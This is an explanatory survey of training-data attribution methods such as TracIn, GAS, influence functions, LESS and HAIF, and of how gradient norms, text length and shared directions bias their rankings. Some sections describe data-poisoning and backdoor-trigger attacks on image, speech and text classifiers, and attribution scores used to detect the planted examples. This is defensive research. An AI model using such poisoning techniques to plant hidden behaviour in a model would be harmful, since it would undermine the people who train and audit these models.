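TracInCP weights each checkpoint by the norm of the test input's gradient, and GAS removes this weighting by dividing by that norm. If the gradient has norms of 5, 0.5 and 0.05 at three checkpoints with equal learning rates, TracInCP gives the first about 90% of the total weight, while GAS gives each a third. Hammoudeh and Lowd expect the test norm to be largest early in training and at checkpoints where the model predicts a different label from its final one. They argue that the features responsible for the final prediction do not yet dominate at those checkpoints, so dividing by the test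 norm gives more weight to the later, more relevant checkpoints. However, unlike TracIn scores, GAS scores cannot be interpreted as approximating how much the test loss fell.

### Handwritten zeros among photographs

Hammoudeh and Lowd's main demonstration uses a group of training examples whose combined effect is known. They trained networks to distinguish frogs from airplanes using 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST labeled "airplane". Networks trained only on the photographs got 47.5% of new zeros wrong, which is close to chance. Hammoudeh and Lowd chose frogs and airplanes because, of all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, this pair gave the error rate closest to 50%. Networks trained on both the photographs and the zeros always classified new zeros as airplanes. The added zeros were clearly responsible, so a good method should rank them above the photographs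 when it is applied to a new zero.

They trained 30 ResNet9 convolutional networks from different random starting parameters. For each network, they picked a random test zero and ranked the training set by influence on it. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of zeros among the examples above a cutoff in the ranking, and recall is the share of the training set's 150 zeros above that cutoff. The area is 1 if all 150 zeros come first and about 0.015 for a random order.

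None of the original scores consistently ranked zeros among the top five. The influence function gave its highest scores to frogs, which have the opposite label. TracInCP did best of the four. Renormalization improved every method and increased the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 25 times. The top five examples were then consistently zeros, and GAS performed much better than the other methods.

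The losses during training explain the difference. The zeros' median loss was usually several orders of magnitude below that of the photographs, and the ratio of the two groups' median gradient norms closely followed their losses. The influence function and representer points use only the final parameters, where the zeros' gradients were tiny. TracIn and TracInCP also include earlier checkpoints, and at some of these the zeros still had the higher loss. The zeros' median loss varied by seven orders of magnitude within the third epoch alone, so TracIn could give similar zeros very different scores depending on their batches.

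Hammoudeh and Lowd deliberately made the task unrealistically easy. Handwritten zeros look so different from photographs of frogs and airplanes that many similarity measures would probably separate them. The original scores' failure is therefore more informative than the renormalized scores' success.

### The group effect

The zeros had low losses because there were so many of them. Training on each one helped the network classify the others correctly, an example of what Hammoudeh and Lowd call a group effect.

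A model with one weight $w$ shows how this works. Suppose $m$ identical training examples have a target of 1, the model predicts $w$ for each, and there is a small penalty on large weights. The total loss is

$$\tfrac{m}{2}(1-w)^2+\tfrac12w^2,$$

which is lowest at $w=m/(m+1)$.

| | One example | 150 identical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| Error on each example | 0.5 | 0.0066 |
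| Fall in prediction after removing one | 0.5 | 0.00004 |
| Fall in prediction after removing all | 0.5 | 0.993 |

The gradient of each of the 150 examples is about 1/75 as long as that of the single example. The influence function correctly predicts that removing one of the 150 will have almost no effect. But its predictions for all 150 add up to a fall of only 0.0066, while the actual fall is 0.993. The influence function does not account for how the errors on the remaining examples grow as others are removed.

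In the experiment with the zeros, the original scores could likewise roughly match leave-one-out effects and still fail to identify the group. Hammoudeh and Lowd wanted to find the group, so they counted that failure as an error.

Renormalization removes the penalty on the group's members for their low losses, but it does not measure the group's size. An isolated example gets the same score as one of 150 copies if its gradient points in the same direction. Hammoudeh and Lowd get information about the group from all the scores together. They identify the likely target of an attack by looking for a test input with an unusually large number of very high scores.

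### Planted attacks and ordinary data

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested four published attacks on image, speech and text classifiers. In one, an attacker slightly alters 50 of 25,000 training images so that the network misclassifies a chosen test image. GAS found the altered images with a precision-recall area of 0.91, compared with 0.50 for TracInCP and 0.10 for the influence function. In a speech-recognition attack, some clean recordings had much longer gradients than any of the malicious ones, so gradient length did not reliably identify the malicious recordings.

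Using several checkpoints helped even after renormalization. The next table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for three attacks when GAS used only the starting parameters, only the final parameters, or all saved checkpoints.

| Attack | Start only | End only | All checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One changed pixel marks images for misclassification as "dog" | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Altered images make one bird look like a dog | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
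| Altered text changes the predicted sentiment of one negative review | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.998 |

Attacks like these favor renormalization because the attacker wants a strong effect on a few inputs and almost none on the rest. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore also ran an experiment without malicious examples. They trained a ResNet9 on eight CIFAR-10 classes, then trained it further to distinguish the other two. As test inputs, they chose images that such networks misclassified 10–20% of the time, so that a small change in the training data could have a visible effect. For each image, they removed a percentage of the highest-ranked training examples, trained 20 new models from the same pretrained parameters, and recorded how often the models misclassified the image. They used 30 test images for each of five pairs of classes.

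When Hammoudeh and Lowd removed training examples chosen by any version of the influence function, TracIn or TracInCP, the error rate rose more than when they removed random examples. Representer points did worse than random removal. The renormalized scores did as well as or better than the originals at every percentage of the training set removed. Up to about 5%, the renormalized influence function and GAS performed similarly. Above about 10%, the effect of the renormalized influence function leveled off, while that of GAS kept growing. A variant that scales each layer separately did best except at the highest percentages, where GAS was slightly ahead.

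This is stronger evidence than the class tests because it measures what happens after retraining. However, the comparison with random removal is not entirely fair. If the top-ranked 10% all have the test image's label, removing them deletes a fifth of that class, which alone would push new models toward the other class. Removing random images with the same label would have been a better control. This problem affects the comparison between original and renormalized scores less, since dividing by a norm doesn't change the sign of a score at a single checkpoint. The experiment also removed examples in groups, so it does not test leave-one-out predictions.

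### Different divisors

The renormalized influence function and relative influence divide by different quantities. Renormalization divides by the gradient norm, $\lVert g\rVert$. Parameter-relative influence divides by the length of the parameter shift, $\lVert H^{-1}g\rVert$, and loss-relative influence divides by the square root of self-influence, $\sqrt{g^\top H^{-1}g}$.

Suppose the Hessian is diagonal, with a curvature of 10 along the first parameter and 0.1 along the second. Training example P has gradient (1, 0) and Q has gradient (0, 1). Both gradients have norm 1, so renormalization changes nothing. But the parameter shifts are (0.1, 0) for P and (0, 10) for Q, a hundredfold difference in length. For a test gradient of (1, 0.05), which points almost exactly along P's, the scores are:

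| Score | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.1 | **0.5** |
| Renormalized influence function | 0.1 | **0.5** |
| Loss-relative influence | **0.32** | 0.16 |
| Parameter-relative influence | **1** | 0.05 |
| Gradient cosine | **1.00** | 0.05 |

Q ranks first under the renormalized influence function because curvature along the second parameter is low, even though its gradient has a cosine of only 0.05 with the test gradient. In linear regression, renormalization removes the effect of the residual's size and the input's length, but an input that points in a rare direction still gets a high score. This may be useful for finding such inputs. It also means that an example with a very large effect on the whole model can still rank first for many test examples, which relative influence is designed to prevent.

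Hammoudeh and Lowd preferred the gradient norm partly because it works with methods that don't use a Hessian, such as TracInCP. They also considered relative influence impractical because estimating a single inverse-Hessian product could take several hours. The layer-by-layer approximations that Barshan and colleagues used avoid most of this computation.

Another option is to divide only by the length of the error term. This removes the low-loss penalty but keeps differences in how sensitive the model's output is to its parameters. When Hammoudeh and Lowd tried this with TracInCP, it found the handwritten zeros almost perfectly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.998, and did better than GAS. The two methods performed similarly on attacks that used hidden triggers in images and speech, but GAS did better on the text attack, which used RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million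 parameters. Hammoudeh and Lowd attribute this mainly to the sensitivity term, whose size can vary widely in a model that large. Dividing by the full gradient norm also corrects for that variation, and is easier to implement because standard software returns the full gradient but not the separate error term.

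## Large gradients from particular layers, tokens and training steps

Gradient cosine divides an example's whole gradient by its norm. This scales every entry by the same factor, so the largest part of the gradient remains the largest. An oversized part can come from one layer of the network, one token of a text or, in scores summed over several checkpoints, one point in training. It can dominate the example's score, much as an outlier example can dominate a dot-product ranking.

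The effect is easiest to see with layers. Let $g_l$ and $g'_l$ be the parts of the training and test gradients that belong to layer $l$, and let $s_l$ and $s'_l$ be their shares of the squared norms. Then

$$\cos(g',g)=\sum_l \sqrt{s'_l\,s_l}\;\cos(g'_l,g_l).$$

If one layer holds 90% of the squared norm of both the training and test gradients, its cosine has a weight of 0.9 in the overall cosine, and the other layers' cosines have a total weight of at most 0.1. A training example with a cosine of 1 in every other layer and 0 in this one therefore gets an overall cosine of at most 0.1. An example with a cosine of 0.2 in this layer and 0 in the others gets 0.18 and ranks higher.

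### Layers

Hammoudeh and Lowd trained ResNet9 networks to tell airplanes from birds on data that contained an attack, and tracked the gradient of an attacked test image throughout training. The first convolutional layer and the final linear layer hold only 0.03% and 0.01% of the network's parameters, but together they made up more than half of the gradient norm. On average, a parameter in these two layers contributed over 2,000 times as much to the norm as a parameter elsewhere. Which of the two layers contributed more depended on whether the attacker had changed a single pixel or spread faint noise over the whole image.

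Their remedy is layerwise renormalization, which divides each layer's part of the gradient by its own norm. Applied to GAS, the sum of gradient cosines over checkpoints, it gives GAS-L:

$$\text{GAS-L}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\sum_l\cos(g'_{i,l},g_{i,l}).$$

The only change to the algorithm is to compute one norm per layer instead of one for the whole gradient, so the amount of computation is about the same.

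GAS-L improved only modestly on GAS. In tests on four published attacks, each method was best at finding the malicious examples in one case, and they performed similarly in the other two. Layerwise scaling helped the renormalized influence function more, raising its area under the precision-recall curve by up to 3.5 times. The algorithm that approximates the inverse Hessian can produce very large values in some layers, which then dominate the score even when the training gradient has unit length.

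If every layer has the same weight, a layer with 0.01% of the parameters in a ten-layer network supplies a tenth of the possible score, even if its gradient is mostly noise. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) trained a small text encoder to imitate gradient-cosine rankings. They left out the gradients of the model's output layer and vocabulary embeddings because they were noisy and made the encoder harder to train.

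### Text length

A language model's loss on a text is usually the average of its losses on the individual tokens, so the text's gradient is the average of its token gradients. Averaging makes the norm depend on length. Suppose each token's gradient consists of a part $\mu$ common to the whole text and independent noise with total variance $\sigma^2$. For a text of $T$ tokens, the expected squared norm is

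$$\mathbb{E}\lVert g\rVert^2=\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{T}.$$

If $\mu$ has norm 1 and $\sigma^2$ is 100, a 4-token text has a gradient norm of about 5.1 and a 100-token text has a norm of about 1.4. In this model, noise makes a short text's dot-product score vary more without raising it on average. The noise in the score is typically five times as large for the 4-token text as for the 100-token text, so short texts tend to fill both the top and the bottom of the ranking. If the loss were summed over tokens instead of averaged, long texts would have the larger gradients.

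In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) discuss this noise model as a possible explanation for why gradient norms fell steeply as responses got longer in instruction-tuning data, which teaches language models to follow instructions. They doubt that the noise is independent, because the tokens of a text are related to each other.

LESS selects training data for a target task from a large pool, given a few examples of the task. It trains a model on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs and saves a checkpoint after each. At each checkpoint, it computes the cosine between each candidate's gradient and the average gradient of the target examples. It adds up each candidate's cosines, weighted by the learning rate, and keeps the 5% of the pool with the highest totals. To test the choice of cosine, Xia and colleagues also selected data by dot product and trained Llama 2 7B on each selection.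 The table shows the model's score on each target task, with the average length of the selected data in parentheses.

| Target task | Random selection | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

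The dot product chose very short examples for every task, and its selections did slightly worse than random ones on two of the three. Cosine improved all the scores by three to four points. It still chose short examples for MMLU, but that is reasonable there because MMLU answers are single letters.

Length affects gradients in the same way in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own responses. *LearnAlign* (2025) found that longer responses had smaller gradient norms, and that selecting data with unscaled gradients favored short examples and gave worse results. *ClusterUCB* (2025) also normalizes gradients before taking their inner product, to reduce length bias.

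*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) shows that the bias can also affect which behavior the data rewards. In the preference data it examined, each pair has a response that people chose and one that they rejected. The chosen response was the shorter one in 40.3% of all pairs. When each method selected 10% of the pairs, that share rose to 80.6% for TracIn, 57.2% for influence functions and 45.3% for TRAK. The differences almost disappeared when the methods kept 90% of the data. The audit used one random seed and did not test whether models trained on the selected pairs learned to prefer short answers.

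Cosine does not make a score independent of length. In the noise model, it would favor long texts, because averaging over more tokens brings the gradient's direction closer to $\mu$. If the test gradient points along $\mu$, the cosine is typically about 0.2 for the 4-token text and 0.7 for the 100-token text. However, *TRIM* (2025) reports a bias in the other direction. When LESS selected data for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the examples it selected averaged 323 tokens, shorter than those selected by TRIM's method, which compares individual tokens. Either the noise model leaves out something important, or shorter examples matched the mathematics problems better for other reasons.

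### What Adam changes

LESS also adapts the gradients to Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and moves each parameter in proportion to $m/\sqrt{v}$. A parameter whose gradients are usually large therefore moves less for a gradient of a given size. LESS replaces each candidate's gradient with the Adam update it would cause, but uses plain gradients for the target examples (*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, 2026).

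At a single checkpoint, LESS therefore ranks candidates by the cosine between the target gradient and the Adam step that training on the candidate would produce. Parameter-relative influence has the same form but uses the inverse-Hessian shift instead of the Adam step.

Adam's first step removes most differences in norm because it moves almost every parameter by the same distance. Later in training, $v$ comes almost entirely from earlier examples, so a candidate with twice the gradient adds nearly twice as much to the update. Xia and colleagues found that the norms of Adam updates also fell quickly with length, so they still needed the cosine.

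Because of the running average $m$, every candidate's update includes the same contribution from earlier gradients. If the candidate's own gradient is small, this shared contribution makes up most of the update and largely determines its direction. Scaling the finished update to unit length does not change that direction, so gradient size still has some effect on the LESS ranking.

In a separate comparison, Xia and colleagues selected data using plain gradients, only the signs of the gradients, or full Adam updates. Average scores across the three tasks were 49.7 with plain gradients, 47.8 with signs and 50.5 with Adam updates, compared with 46.0 for random selection. Signs did worst of the three methods, even though using them gives every vector the same length. Plain gradients gave most of the improvement over random selection that Adam updates did.

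A small training step on a text with a large gradient can change the target loss more, so Xia and colleagues don't regard the preference for short texts as an error in the influence formula. They argue that the underlying problem is scoring whole texts when only some of their tokens are helpful. Selecting individual tokens would be better, but they thought it required too much computation at the time.

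### Tokens with large gradients

Suppose a text has three tokens with gradients (10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), and the test gradient is (0, 1). Two of the token gradients equal the test gradient, but the sum of all three is (10, 2), which has a cosine of only 0.20 with the test gradient. Dividing the sum by its norm doesn't change its direction, so the cosine stays at 0.20. Scaling each token's gradient to unit length before adding gives (1, 2), which raises the cosine to 0.89.

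Liu and Yang (2024) encountered this problem in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* when they tried to find the source of personal information in a model's output. They trained GPT-2 and Qwen1.5 models on biographies of invented people, which included dates of birth, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses, and then asked the models about these details. An attribution method succeeded if it ranked the biography of the person in question first.

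Existing influence functions kept returning documents that contained tokens with large gradients. When Liu and Yang removed such documents and retrained, the parameters sometimes changed very little or not at all. Their method, HAIF, scales the gradient $g_j$ of every token to unit length, adds the results, and scales the sum again:

$$\text{HAIF}(z,z')=g'\cdot u\!\left(\sum_j u(g_j)\right),\qquad u(v)=\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

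HAIF improved tracing accuracy on this task by 21% to 74% over the best existing influence function for each model. The improvement was 3% to 46% on a harder task, where the answer did not appear in the training text. For example, a document might state that someone was born on a certain festival, and the question would ask for the date.

Liu and Yang explain these results by proving that upper limits on the errors of influence estimates grow with the token's gradient norm. They also retrained a simple digit classifier 100 times, leaving out a different training image each time, and found that errors in the predicted parameter change grew in proportion to the image's gradient norm. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because examples with larger effects would have proportionally larger errors even if every estimate were wrong by the same percentage. The documents whose removal changed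 almost nothing are more direct evidence that influence functions overrate large gradients, but Liu and Yang present them as individual examples.

A potential drawback of HAIF is that scaling each token's gradient to unit length gives a comma that the model predicts almost perfectly, and whose gradient is therefore tiny, the same weight as a name or a date. A long text may contain hundreds of such predictable tokens.

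### Confident tokens and the log-odds loss

Yu and colleagues make a more limited correction. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the usual cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$. The negative log-odds loss compares $p$ with the probability of all other tokens:

$$L_{\text{CE}}=-\log p,\qquad L_{\text{NLO}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Their derivatives with respect to $p$ are $-1/p$ and $-1/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. By the chain rule,

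$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{NLO}}.$$

The cross-entropy gradient is the log-odds gradient multiplied by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, so the two point in the same direction. This factor is the low-loss penalty for a single token. The log-odds loss removes it but keeps the token's sensitivity term, and its error vector has a length between about 1 and 1.41.

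For a single token, dividing by the gradient norm would also cancel the factor $1-p$. A document contains many tokens with different probabilities, so these factors change the direction of the summed gradient, and normalizing the sum cannot restore it. If a model has learned a fact well, cross-entropy gives little weight to the tokens that state it.

Yu and colleagues tested this correction on their benchmark of invented facts, using the open language model Qwen3.5-4B. One task uses 50 of the made-up functions that always return the same value. Between 1 and 50 documents describe each function, in formats such as tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. A harder version adds one distractor per document, a single line that copies the wording of the test question and ends with the same value but is about a different function. In another task, the model learns rules for sending objects to one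 of two queues. For example, a piece of luggage goes to the "Birch" queue if it has a red strap, whatever its other properties.

Besides changing the loss, they tried scoring each document by the average of its ten highest token scores, so that irrelevant tokens could not dilute the result. They report one setting in detail, which used the plain dot product, 50 documents per function, and distractors. In that setting, averaging the ten highest token scores raised Recall@N, the share of a fact's $N$ documents in the top $N$, from 0.01 to 0.30. Log-odds gradients alone raised it to 0.35, and both changes together raised it to 1.00.

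The next table gives recall averaged over different numbers of documents per fact. EK-FAC is an influence function, and TrackStar scales each document's curvature-corrected gradient to unit length.

| Task | Method | Standard score | Top 10 tokens | Log-odds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| | EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | TrackStar | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
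| Functions with distractors | Dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| | EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| | TrackStar | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Queue rules | Dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| | EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| | TrackStar | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

On the functions task without distractors, replacing the dot product with gradient cosine raised recall only from 0.07 to 0.08. Cosine divides the summed gradient by one norm for the whole document, so it could not correct the large differences between tokens that mattered here. With log-odds gradients, which reweight the tokens before adding them, both the dot product and cosine reached 0.99.

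The token scores support this explanation. With cross-entropy, a function's value was rarely much more common among the ten highest-scoring tokens than elsewhere in the document. With log-odds, on the task without distractors, it was 5 to 11 times as common among those tokens as elsewhere. For one document about a queue rule, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to item names and ranked the document 1,499th out of 1,500. Log-odds gave the highest scores to the words for the outcome and ranked the document 12th.

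Averaging scores over tokens favors the distractors because they are short, with about 12 tokens each compared with about 240 for a typical document. When Yu and colleagues summed the log-odds scores instead, recall with distractors rose from 0.05 to 0.85 for the dot product and from 0.18 to 0.99 for EK-FAC. Averaging only the top ten tokens also avoids the problem, since every document has at least ten. TrackStar's recall did not recover, possibly because its normalization also favors short documents, but Yu and colleagues did not check this.

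TRAK uses log-odds gradients but multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens, which can strongly penalize low-loss documents. The model had memorized the documents that taught the functions, so their factor was only about 0.007 to 0.009, compared with about 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors. As a result, a distractor ranked first for every question.

These models had learned their documents unusually well, and fine-tuning had lowered their accuracy on a general knowledge test by 16 to 30 percentage points. A model that sees most of its training text only once may be less confident about the relevant tokens, so the log-odds loss would have less to correct. The benchmark also counts every highly ranked distractor as a mistake. Training on a distractor probably makes its value more likely after the same wording, so some of these rankings may reflect real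 influence.

Attribution got worse with more documents per fact. On the functions task, the recall of standard EK-FAC fell from 0.70 with one document per function to 0.45 with 50. Because Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps about the same, the model went through the set with one document per function 200 times, but the set with 50 only four times. The drop could therefore come from the larger number of documents or the smaller number of passes.

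Changing the loss takes almost no extra computation. Scoring individual tokens takes more, from about 15% extra for one version of TracIn to two and a half times as much for methods that project each layer's gradient. Users must also choose how many tokens to keep, and the right number varies. The queue rules needed more tokens than the functions did, and a real training set has no known answers to guide the choice.

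### Retraining without the top-ranked documents

Yu and colleagues also tested the log-odds correction by retraining mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters. Its 1.56 million training examples were made from sentences that state facts. For 50 facts the model had learned, they removed the 11,522 highest-ranked examples, retrained the model with eight random seeds, and measured how far accuracy on those facts fell.

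| Method | Standard score | Log-odds | Log-odds, top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 points | 40 points | not available |
| EK-FAC | 30 points | 44 points | 46 points |
| Dot product | 7 points | 22 points | 23 points |

Log-odds helped all three methods, but selecting the top tokens made little difference. For TRAK, the only change was dropping the factor that gives confidently predicted examples less weight, which made the effect of removal five times as large.

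The test does not show how much of the benefit came from correcting imbalances within each example. The scores used only the loss on the short missing answer in each sentence, so the log-odds loss mostly changed the weight of whole examples. Normalizing each gradient would also have removed much of that difference, but Yu and colleagues did not test gradient cosine here.

The results also cast doubt on using labeled sources as the correct answer. Removing every example that annotators had marked as stating one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. The log-odds rankings had larger effects partly because they included examples that teach a general pattern, such as what kind of answer a question about a birthplace needs. Removing them lowered accuracy on other facts about the same kinds of relation by 8 to 15 points but had little effect on unrelated facts.

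### Checkpoints and noise levels

In TracInCP, the norms of the training and test gradients both multiply each checkpoint's contribution, and both are usually large while the loss is high. If both norms fall from 5 to 0.5 to 0.05 over three checkpoints with equal learning rates, the first checkpoint has 99% of the total weight, compared with about 90% if only the test norm falls. When both fall, a cosine similarity of 0.02 between the two gradients at the first checkpoint adds about twice as much to the score as perfect alignment at the other two combined.

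Falling learning rates give early training even more weight. Xia and colleagues point out that an example could score highly just because it appeared early in an epoch, when the rate was higher. LESS therefore uses the average learning rate of each epoch.

The large weight on early checkpoints is partly justified, because large gradients move the model further. But later training can reinforce or undo those changes. Liu and Yang note that TracIn omits the term for how an early parameter change alters later training steps.

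GAS removes this weighting. In Yu and colleagues' task with distractors, normalizing TracIn's gradients in the same way raised recall from 0.06 to 0.72 when both versions used log-odds gradients over whole documents. Some of this gain probably came from removing the advantage of short distractors, since cosine similarity also did much better than the dot product when only the final checkpoint was used.

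Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, have a similar imbalance between noise levels. Each training step adds noise to an image and trains the model to remove it. A randomly chosen number called the timestep sets the amount of noise. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024) found that the gradient norm depends strongly on the timestep. If two equally relevant images get timesteps with gradient norms of 10 and 1, TracIn gives the first image ten times the score of the second. Images trained on at large-norm timesteps then seem influential for many unrelated outputs.

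The paper's method, Diffusion-ReTrac, renormalizes the gradients. This improved specificity, meaning how closely the results were tied to the test image, by more than 60%. Higher specificity alone does not prove that the scores measure influence better, and neither do the varied lists that relative influence returns. Scoring every image at the same timesteps would remove the effect of chance, but without renormalization the timesteps with the largest gradients would still determine most of the score.

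## Shared influence that remains after normalization

The corrections described so far change the length of a gradient or of some part of it. But a training example can also rank first for many test inputs because of the direction of its gradient. If the gradients of many test inputs share a direction, a training example whose gradient points the same way scores fairly high for all of them. Gradient cosine cannot correct this because it depends only on direction.

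Suppose two test inputs have gradients (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). They share the third component and differ in the first two. Three training examples have gradients A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and S = (0, 0, 0.4). A matches the component unique to the first input, B matches the component unique to the second, and S matches only the shared component.

| Test gradient | Dot product with A | with B | with S | Cosine with A | with B | with S |
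|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 2) | **1** | 0 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0 | **0.89** |
| (0, 1, 2) | 0 | **1** | 0.8 | 0 | 0.45 | **0.89** |

The dot product ranks A first for the first input and B first for the second. Cosine ranks S first for both, even though S has the shortest gradient, so normalization causes the repeated top result in this example. A training example with gradient (1, 0, 2) would outrank S for the first input under cosine. As with outliers, the problem is worst when the training set contains no close match to the input.

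How far one example can lead depends on how well the test gradients agree. Scale each of $T$ test gradients to unit length and call their average $d$. The average cosine of a training gradient $g$ with the test gradients is then

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos(g,g'_t)=\lVert d\rVert\,\cos(g,d).$$

The length of $d$ is 1 if all the test gradients point the same way and near 0 if they share no common direction. It is also the highest average cosine that any training example's gradient can have with the test gradients.

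### Splitting scores into global, group and specific parts

Han and colleagues measured this shared component in music-generation models. They used two sizes each of MusicGen and InspireMusic, which turn a text prompt into a sequence of audio tokens, and fine-tuned them on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks. Each model then generated 480 outputs, five for each of 96 prompts from 12 genres. Han and colleagues scored every segment for every output with several attribution methods.

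They first standardized the scores. If $\tau_{it}$ is the score of segment $i$ for output $t$, subtracting the mean of all segments' scores for that output and dividing by their standard deviation gives $z_{it}$. This keeps each output's ranking but prevents outputs with large gradients from dominating the averages. The global part of a segment's score is its average over all outputs:

$$z_i^{\text{glob}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}z_{it}.$$

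They subtracted the global part and sorted the outputs into 12 clusters with similar remaining scores, using the standard k-means algorithm. The group part is the average of what remains within a cluster $G_c$:

$$z_{i,c}^{\text{grp}}=\frac{1}{|G_c|}\sum_{t\in G_c}\big(z_{it}-z_i^{\text{glob}}\big).$$

The specific part is what remains of $z_{it}$ after subtracting the global and group parts. For example, if a segment has scores of 3.2, 2.8, 1.1 and 0.9 for four outputs, and the first two outputs form one cluster and the last two another, then the global part is 2, the group parts are +1 and −1, and the specific parts are 0.2, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1.

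Han and colleagues measured each part's share of the scores by squaring the part, summing over all segments and outputs, and dividing by the sum of all squared scores. The three shares add up to 1. The global share equals the average correlation between the score lists of two outputs, counting each list's correlation of 1 with itself. Unrelated lists would have a global share of 1/480, or about 0.002, and random clusters would have a group share of about 0.02.

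The table shows the global share followed by the group share. TRAK weights gradients by curvature, more strongly when its constant $\lambda$ is smaller.

| Method | MusicGen-S | MusicGen-L | InspireMusic-Base | InspireMusic-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.106 / 0.212 | 0.131 / 0.151 | 0.360 / 0.113 | 0.403 / 0.118 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.106 / 0.209 | 0.128 / 0.148 | 0.359 / 0.113 | 0.401 / 0.119 |
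| TracInCP | 0.135 / 0.239 | 0.139 / 0.214 | 0.454 / 0.128 | 0.651 / 0.173 |
| LoGra | 0.059 / 0.073 | 0.070 / 0.070 | 0.132 / 0.076 | 0.134 / 0.101 |
| TRAK, $\lambda=1$ | 0.032 / 0.038 | 0.023 / 0.032 | 0.042 / 0.041 | 0.036 / 0.048 |
| TRAK, $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.019 / 0.033 | 0.014 / 0.028 | 0.019 / 0.035 | 0.022 / 0.041 |

Switching from the dot product to cosine similarity left the global share almost unchanged. In InspireMusic-1.5B, the score lists of two outputs had an average correlation of about 0.40 under either method. These shares cover all 30,000 segments, so they do not measure how often the same few segments ranked at the top.

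### Alignment and gradient norm

For the dot product and cosine, Han and colleagues found that each segment's global part had a rank correlation of 0.99 or 1.00 with its alignment, meaning its cosine with the common direction $d$. Earlier work had attributed global influence to large gradient norms, but the rank correlation with the norm was between −0.06 and 0.15.

Han and colleagues caution that the second result largely follows from how the two scores are defined, since the formula for the average cosine reduces to a segment's alignment times a constant. They therefore rely on the weak correlation with the norm. This evidence also has a weakness. Standardized scores are centered on zero, so a large norm raises positive scores and lowers negative ones, and the correlation could be near zero even if norms determined which segments had the most extreme scores. The comparison between the two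 methods is more convincing, because cosine removes the norms and the global share barely changed.

LoGra and TRAK weight gradients by curvature, so their scores are less certain to correlate with alignment. Their correlations with alignment still ranged from 0.29 to 0.71, while their correlations with the norm never exceeded 0.17 in absolute value.

The length of $d$ was between 0.19 and 0.29 in the four models. For 480 unrelated gradients, it would be about 0.05. Even if the five outputs from each prompt had identical gradients and the gradients from different prompts were unrelated, it would be about 0.10. The gradients from different prompts therefore share a direction.

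The study provides less evidence about how much large norms distort attribution in other settings. All the segments were equally long, so length could not cause the norm differences it causes between texts of different lengths. The close agreement between the dot product and cosine also suggests that norms varied little in this data. A common direction can evidently produce global influence without outliers, but a dataset could have both problems.

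### Removing the shared influences

Han and colleagues then tested whether the three parts correspond to real effects. For the global part, they removed the 3,000 segments with the highest values, fine-tuned the original model again, and measured the average log-probability per token of all 480 outputs. As a control, they removed 3,000 random segments instead. For the group part, they measured how much more the log-probability fell in the targeted cluster than in the others. For the specific part, they made the same comparison between the targeted prompt and other prompts in its cluster.

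The table shows these drops in thousandths, for segments selected by dot product and then by TRAK with $\lambda=1$. The columns measure different things, so only values within a column are comparable.

| Model | Selected by global part | Selected by group part | Selected by specific part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen-S | 1.79 / 3.42 | 1.15 / 3.13 | 5.89 / 7.23 |
| MusicGen-L | 0.88 / 2.42 | 0.68 / 2.48 | 2.81 / 3.21 |
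| InspireMusic-Base | 14.86 / 16.79 | 6.14 / 10.48 | 22.24 / 23.12 |
| InspireMusic-1.5B | 11.66 / 18.84 | 7.46 / 9.98 | 9.83 / 11.80 |

Removing segments with high global parts made the outputs as a whole less likely in every model. The effects were small, with the largest global drop, 0.0188, lowering a typical token's probability by about 2%. But they mean the shared component at least partly reflects real influence, so whether to remove it depends on what the scores are for.

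TRAK's global selections had larger effects than the dot product's in all four models, although its global share was much smaller. A method's global share therefore does not indicate how well it identifies globally influential examples.

What the clusters represent is unclear. Two outputs in the same cluster shared a genre 9% to 20% of the time, compared with 8% by chance, and simple audio features matched the clusters only a little better. The choice of groups also affects the specific part. When Han and colleagues grouped outputs by cluster instead of genre, about half of the 50 segments with the highest specific parts changed for the dot product, cosine and TracInCP, and 20% to 36% changed for the other methods.

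### How curvature weighting shrinks common directions

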